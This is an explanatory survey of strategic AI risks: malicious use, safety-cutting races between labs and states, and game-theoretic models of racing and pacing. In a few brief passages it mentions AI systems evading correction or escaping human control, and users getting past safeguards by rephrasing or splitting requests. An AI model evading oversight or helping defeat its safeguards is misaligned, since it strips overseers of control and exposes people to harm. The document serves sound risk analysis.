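# Strategic risks from AI: malicious use, racing between developers and states, and great-power stability

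## What are strategic risks from AI?

Strategic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that could result from what people, companies and governments choose to do with the technology or because of it. These harms can occur even when the AI works as its makers intended. There are three main kinds. Companies and states that compete to build the most capable systems may spend too little time and money on making them safe. Criminals, terrorists or governments may use AI to hurt people, which specialists call malicious use or misuse. AI may also alter the military balance between great powers in ways that make war between them more likely.

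Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing text, programming and carrying out tasks on a computer. Few developers can afford to build a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of US dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The United States and China together produced almost nine-tenths of the notable models of 2024.

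### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when someone fakes a video of a politician to disrupt an election. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted both categories but argued that they leave out a great deal.

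They objected that both headings direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers who think this way turn to ethics guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the culprit. Often the chain of causes is much longer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway network of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to start and widen a war that most of them entered for defensive reasons. The railways neither malfunctioned nor were misused. Historians still dispute how much they mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

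Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third perspective, structure, meaning the incentives people face and the situations they act in. One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether one person behaving better would prevent the harm. That might prevent an accident or a misuse, but a structural danger would stay about the same, because somebody else in the same position would do what that person didn't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

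AI and the strategic environment influence each other. For example, by improving sensors and data processing, AI might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state would then fear for its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack (its second-strike capability) and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI weapons.

Competition and other structural pressures can also change how AI systems are designed. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive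 who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Under the old scheme this was an accident, but more or better engineers would have removed only part of the cause.

The remedies differ too, because legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives of every firm in a country at once, but no authority can do the same for countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

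*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks into four categories by type of cause. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and covers only very large-scale disasters.

| Category | Kind of cause | Example | Nearest heading in the 2019 division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen | Misuse |
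| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies hand decisions to machines because their rivals might | Structure |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A careless company lets a dangerous model leak | Accident |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the technology | A system pursues a flawed goal and evades correction | Accident |

The newer scheme splits the old accident category into risks from careless organisations and risks from technology that even a careful organisation might fail to control. It also adds a category for racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible to avoid falling behind a rival. This category includes war between great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues consider failure to coordinate and stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover.

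That judgement is far from standard. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications. Competition between developers or states makes up 1% of the entries and appears in 21% of the classifications, whereas 57% of the classifications cover cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These figures measure how often writers list a risk, not how large it is. Still, official surveys show the same neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses competition separately, as one of the obstacles to managing risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), issued in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, excludes military AI.

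### Where loss of control comes in

Strategic risks are distinct from loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Strategic risks come from what people want or the situation they are in, whereas loss of control usually comes from a system pursuing something its makers did not want. Hendrycks and colleagues think the control problem requires relatively more technical research, while social measures such as regulation and international agreements can do more against malicious use and racing.

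Racing can increase the risk of losing control of an AI system when it is released. For a loss of control to occur, a system needs the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. People shape that environment when they choose whether to connect a system to a power grid or a bank, and whether to let it run code or move money without asking. A company that is afraid of falling behind may grant this access too early, or release a system it does not know how to control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team in an intense race that mistakes general gains in capability for progress on safety, and so leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting system.

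Malicious use and loss of control also overlap in a second way, which gets less attention. Somebody could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape human control, either out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI.

### The actors

Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and decide how long to test them. They know more about those models than outsiders do, and they have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models, but most such measures remain voluntary.

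Other developers, and sometimes the same ones, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and organisations with little money benefit a good deal from them. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that if ten groups could each publish a dangerous model, one group's decision to publish exposes everyone to the risk, even if the other nine decide against it.

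States regulate AI companies, compete with each other through them, and buy AI for their armed forces. Some also have links to hackers, and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Criminals mostly want money, and AI helps them reach more victims and disguise themselves. The World Internet Conference cites campaigns, recorded by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation since April 2025, in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials and gain access to accounts, information or funds. There are far fewer terrorists, but a single successful attack could kill many people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. They worry that AI could give a group with the same aim expert advice whenever it needed it.

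### Three ideas behind the arguments

A **collective action problem** arises when each member of a group does what is best for itself and the group ends up worse off. In climate change, for example, each company gains from its own emissions while everyone bears the warming. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the idea to AI companies. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone test properly. They present this as a possible effect of competition and leave open whether it would hold with different developers, more developers, or other kinds of system. Hendrycks and colleagues give a military example with invented numbers, in which a general who expects a 99% chance of losing a war without some dangerous AI weapon may accept a 10% chance that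 the weapon destroys humanity.

States can face a **security dilemma**, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, described as a situation in which policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. Suppose a government breaks into a rival's computer networks to get early warning of an attack. The rival finds the intruders and cannot tell whether they came to watch or to prepare a strike, so it breaks into the first government's networks in turn. This can happen even if neither government is an aggressor. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article, explains how the dilemma can lead states with compatible goals to war.

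Jervis thought states could avoid this outcome. States cooperate more readily when being betrayed would do them little harm, when they would gain little by betraying others, and when each expects the other to cooperate. If states believe that the winner in AI takes everything, they will expect more harm from being betrayed and more gain from betraying others, which makes cooperation less likely whether or not the belief is true.

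**Strategic stability** is the hardest of the three to pin down because specialists have never agreed on a definition. In the narrowest sense in use, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), it means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. A state that can destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that survive might be tempted to strike in a crisis, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire before its missiles are gone. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) recounts that Cold War arms control theorists wanted limits on both the attacking weapons and the defences for this reason. Washington and Moscow likewise undertook in their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) to seek agreements that "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike".

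### How one risk leads to another

Suppose a company believes that a rival is a few weeks from releasing a better model, so it cuts its own testing short and releases first. The model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks or to limit who may use it, were tested less than planned, and criminals soon find ways around them. Meanwhile, a foreign government sees from the release how far ahead the company's home country is. It cannot be sure that the lead will stay commercial, so it orders its own developers to hurry, which gives them the same reason to cut testing short.

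Some links in this chain are better supported than others. The Uber case shows commercial pressure overriding a safety measure, but in cars rather than frontier models. For the next link, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and less testing would probably leave more such gaps. The last link is mainly inferred from how states have behaved with other weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar sequence as a hypothetical scenario, in which a company in a race saves money on information security and a malicious user obtains the leaked model.

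Malicious use can also directly affect relations between states. If AI helps attackers hide who they are, the victim of a serious cyberattack may retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it. A remedy for one risk also does not always help with the others. Restricting powerful models to a few governments or companies makes it harder for terrorists to use them, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it could worsen inequalities of power if those governments or companies misuse the models.

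### Do the categories hold up?

The main objection to all these schemes is that real cases fall under several headings at once. The AI researcher David Krueger made this objection most bluntly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger argued that the word "accident" makes an obvious danger sound like one that nobody could have predicted, and so excuses developers who should have known better. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that people blame each other for accidents all the time. He also thought newcomers needed the distinction, since many assume that talk of an AI catastrophe means one that a villain causes on purpose.

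The risk categories do overlap, though Byrnes has a point about newcomers. The World Internet Conference sorts risks into five areas but acknowledges that a single incident often involves several of them. Its fifth area, catastrophic and existential risk, groups threats to strategic security with dangerous capabilities and loss of human control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the existing categories fairly subjective and instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether it came from a model's competence or its failure.

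A simpler fix is to stop treating structural risk as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, presents structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a given risk would shrink if the people involved had different incentives. If a state-backed gang steals a model from a company that cut back on security to keep up with a rival, the theft is at once malicious use, an organisational failure and a product of racing. Anyone trying to prevent the next theft has to decide whether to start with the gang, the company's security or the rivalry.

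## Why would competing developers spend less on safety?

A small game with invented numbers shows how a collective action problem can lead companies to cut safety work. Two labs are competing to build a powerful AI system, and each must choose to go carefully or fast. The winner's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the lab was careful and a 30% chance if it was fast. Labs that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time.

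Suppose two labs are racing, and each cares only about its own chance of winning safely. A win has a 95% chance of being safe if the lab was careful and a 70% chance if it went fast. Labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. If its rival is careful, a lab has a 47.5% chance of winning safely by being careful and 56% by going fast. If its rival is fast, the chances are 19% and 35%. Going fast is better for each lab whatever the other does, so both go fast. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab has a 35% chance of winning safely instead of the 47.5% it would have had if both had been careful.

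| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of own safe win | Chance of rival's safe win | Value if a rival's safe win is worth 0.5 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.71 | 5% |
| Fast | Careful | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Careful | Fast | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 25% |
| Fast | Fast | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 30% |

The outcome can change if a lab also values a rival's safe win, say at 0.5. If the rival is careful, being careful is now worth 0.71 and going fast is worth 0.66. Both labs being careful is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. But both going fast is also an equilibrium, because if the rival goes fast, going fast is worth 0.53 and being careful is worth 0.47. A lab that expects its rival to go fast will therefore still go fast. With these numbers, both being careful is an equilibrium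 only if a rival's safe win is worth at least 0.30, and both going fast stops being an equilibrium only if it is worth more than 0.76.

All of this assumes that spending money on safety speeds up development less than spending the same money elsewhere. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. It can hold even if safety work speeds up development, as long as the alternatives speed it up more.

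### Enmity, rivals and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers have often built on. The two-lab game fixes the odds in advance, but this model lets each team choose any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team's capability *c* is set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

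A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the two-lab game, each lab values a rival's safe win at 0.5, so the enmity is 0.5.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/µ per unit trimmed, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s*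 = µ/(*n* × *e*). If this exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

More enmity between teams lowers safety (*s*) because losing to a rival is worse. Adding teams also lowers it, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. A larger µ raises *s* because skill then decides most of the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful but weak ones skimp on safety, so when all the teams happen to be weak, the winner is one that skimped. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. For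 example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

With µ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
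| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows µ or *e* for real companies, so these figures are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size, but even the directions have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ at only 1, making capabilities public reduces the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. Adding teams can also reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. At the same enmity but with µ at 5, the chance is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

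Frontier companies are probably between the last two columns, because they can test the models their rivals have released but not the stronger ones their rivals keep to themselves.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. Their model includes the race's decisiveness, *m*, which is how much a small lead matters. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. At *m* = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

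Risk generally rises with the decisiveness of a race, because cutting corners is attractive only if a little extra speed is likely to win. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities raises or lowers risk. Two states that learn they are far apart will compete less, while two that learn they are nearly level will cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) is above roughly 6 and safer when it is below. Risk is never higher when states know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when each knows only its own.

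This substantially corrects the idea that information is dangerous. Whether it applies to AI depends on how decisive the AI race is, for which there is no good measure. A lab has reason to treat the race as decisive if it expects its AI to speed up its research and so widen a small lead.

The atomic bomb is one of their historical illustrations. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It put far more money into the project, and in 1945 went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so growing certainty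 was not the only change.

Another cited example is the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is clearer evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a buildup than that competition leads anyone to cut safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. That version is probably closer to AI, where several developers train and release powerful models during the same race.

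### Splitting an industry

In these models, each added team brings new resources. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger or break up a company faces a different problem, because the people, money and computers already exist. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. A single owner of all those resources would have no rivals to get ahead of, but when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

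Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size. Below it, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI, but above it, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Firms still race because dropping out does not remove the danger if rivals carry on. This result goes further than a 2019 scenario from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in which companies cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

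Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives two reasons why labs race. A lab that speeds up increases a danger to everyone but considers only its own share of the harm. It also improves its chance of taking the commercial prize from its rivals, even though the total prize stays the same. Both reasons become stronger as the number of labs grows. In Gan's illustrative scenario, two labs put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the upper limit in Gan's model. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

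Those figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 75% is a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest for the prize so that three labs would choose 50%. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how fast real labs race. It does suggest that the shared danger alone would not produce such a race. Without the contest, the three labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 12%. The contest's share of the extra risk from racing is less clear. It is 91% if one removes the contest first, but only 39% if one removes the other cause first.

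### Safer technology, bolder racing

Safety research can make it less dangerous to develop AI quickly, but competing developers may respond by taking bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a self-described preliminary draft, shows that this response can cancel the safety benefit or even reverse it.

In one model, two states gradually learn about a powerful and risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. Waiting can let a state learn enough to use the technology without any risk, but it also gives the rival time to win.

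One of their numerical examples has an enmity of 0.3 and one state in the lead. If each use of the strongest version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states hold back, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both use the strongest version they have at every stage. If researchers reduce the danger of each use from 21% to 16% and the example's other values stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the danger no longer deters the states from using the strongest version.

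From that point on, further safety improvements do help, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. For the same reason, safety research helps more reliably between bitter enemies, who will use their strongest technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a small safety advance until they have a large one. This advice calls for caution, because a researcher would have to know which side of the threshold the rivals are on, and the model covers states deploying weapons rather than companies selling software.

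Gan finds a milder version of the effect among companies. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the three labs kept to their old speed, but they speed up and the risk ends at 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so safety research is still well worth doing in this model.

Armstrong and colleagues found that, when capabilities are public, the danger is greatest when the second team is right behind the first. This is sometimes true in the later model by Stafford and colleagues, but a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal. It has to be capable enough to win by gambling on safety, and hostile enough to think the gamble worthwhile. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may take fewer risks. A laggard with no real chance of winning usually doesn't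 gamble at all. In some other models, rivals hold back of their own accord, but in this one more enmity never makes the race safer.

### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simple race to see what people actually do. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

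The experiment did not support the hypotheses its designers had registered in advance. Players took unsafe options about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the designers then looked for other patterns in decisions by 338 people, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

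The finding that players respond to a rival's last move is better supported than the finding that being ahead or behind affects them. The second effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113), which is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test the shared danger that most of the theory depends on. Company boards may also behave differently from paid volunteers.

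### Do customers reward safety?

Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the most plausible reason in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In established industries, regulation, legal liability and market pressure make a firm pay for much of the damage when its product fails. If AI customers punished unsafe products in the same way, rushing would no longer be a developer's best strategy.

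Tsoy (2026) takes this objection seriously in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

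The competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from the others, and each agency ignores the profits its rivals lose. Competition therefore raises safety spending here but reduces it in the race models.

The provider may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every agency at once, but it can recover only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it sells subscriptions, bargaining gives it half of the surplus from each deal, and the value of its safety data for the agencies' particular tasks grows only with the square root of the amount. As long as the agencies also do some training of their own, the provider then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would collectively be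 willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for the others.

Tsoy finds that stronger competition can reduce total safety spending even among the agencies, because it lowers their profits and therefore how much each can gain from a safer chatbot. Even when they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, that may still be too little, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

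Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, so Tsoy's result is less comforting than it first looks. The model also has only one provider, so it is of little use for predicting how several would compete. By design, it covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Customers can also reward only the safety they can observe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is cutting the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes human time. The first popular uses of AI produced things a person could judge within seconds, such as a chat reply, a picture or a short piece of code. As AI systems take on longer tasks, a buyer may find it more profitable to use the output unchecked. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, market pressure for safety will weaken as the systems become more capable.

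Finally, much of the harm may fall on people who didn't buy the product, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a typical market failure. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but very little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

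## When would rivals slow down on their own?

A large enough disaster would ruin the company that caused it along with all its rivals, which gives each of them a selfish reason to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, yet the teams still cut corners. But those teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond, so one can slow down on condition that the others do too. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such a pause is so hard to arrange.

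### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a fuller answer with their second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, so that safety work can keep up. In this model, a firm paces by keeping its capability at the threshold, so that both rise at speed *g*.

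The danger depends only on the more capable of the two firms. While that firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because a model already ahead of safety stays dangerous until safety catches up.

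Until a disaster happens, each unit of progress a firm makes raises its profits by *α*, and each unit its rival makes lowers them by a smaller amount, *β*. Two firms that advance at the same pace therefore both earn more.

Suppose neither firm is ahead and they choose between racing together and pacing together. Racing moves each firm 1 − *g* faster, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the danger from racing is smaller than this gain, both firms are better off racing, and they will not keep any promise to pace.

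If the danger is larger, both firms would rather slow down. But if a firm expects its rival to race regardless, it expects to lose *β* to the rival's progress whatever it does, so slowing down means giving up the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Unless the danger exceeds that larger amount, even a leading firm, which could reduce the danger by slowing down, is better off racing.

Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does. The two cutoffs divide it into three regions, shown here with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1:

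| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Range if *g* = 0.5 | Range if *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, *g* is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. For two level firms on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 and racing forever 0.34, relative to their starting profits, so both prefer to pace. If one firm has a small lead, it can slow down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. The loss is less than 2%, but it is enough to stop a leader from slowing down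 if it expects its rival to keep racing.

The firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either stops pacing. If the danger is low enough that racing could still make sense, this threat is credible, and it works whenever the firms do better if both pace than if both race.

If capability is already too far above the threshold, firms that would otherwise pace keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing danger for too long. Firms that care more about distant profits pace more readily. Faster safety progress also favours pacing because it lowers both cutoffs, but it never rules out racing entirely, at least in the version where danger rises steadily with distance above the threshold. Work that makes each step beyond the threshold less dangerous can instead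 tip firms back into racing, much as Stafford and colleagues found for rival states.

The model assumes that safety advances by itself, so neither firm has to pay for it, and that both firms know how dangerous racing is. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. A firm that estimates the danger to be below the lower cutoff will race no matter how worried its rival is.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

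Frontier companies use models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival cannot erase that lead by racing in response.

When racing is safe enough for both firms to prefer it, pacing won't last, whatever the lag. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and the maximum lag is longer when the danger is greater. Suppose *g* is 0.5, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, and the unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The formula then gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 for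 a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. Firms that have just enough reason to pace therefore need to see each other's work almost immediately.

Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this by having outside evaluators work within the company, such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

More transparency is not always better, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and the danger comes only from developing, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, it is also possible that neither ever stops and a disaster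 is certain.

Trust matters too, because each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every outcome ends in disaster, but when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels either can happen, and better monitoring can prevent early stopping. With quick detection, a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, so neither stops early. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is even faster. This result applies to a permanent halt, which is harder to agree on than pacing because a firm that stops too soon cannot correct its mistake.

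### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan models how much slower the three labs described earlier, which share the danger of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize, would go if a common rule bound them all. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if the rule sets the same research speed for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint profits.

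To explain the difference, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. Danger adds up over time: a hazard of 1% a month for a year makes a total of 12%, which corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Labs under a common rule would accept another month if it took 0.25% off the total. A racing lab would insist on 8.3%, which has three parts:

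- 0.25% because profits that come later are worth less, which is also the whole of the common rule's requirement
- 0.50% because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates
- 7.5% because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize

The racing lab's requirement is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth, and *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. Gan sets *π* at half and *κ* at 0.075, which gives a lab with a year's head start on a rival 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning. Under a common rule, some lab still wins the prize, but no lab can improve its chances by hurrying, so the second term, which is the largest part of the requirement, disappears.

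The common rule stretches the period to 69 months by cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research to 0.06%, which is close to a halt. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips, and halving the share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months. The labs gain from the longer delay because safety research continues, and each year of it removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research did not reduce the danger, delay would only prolong exposure to it, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

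| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule share | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | 69; its rivals 20 | 57% |
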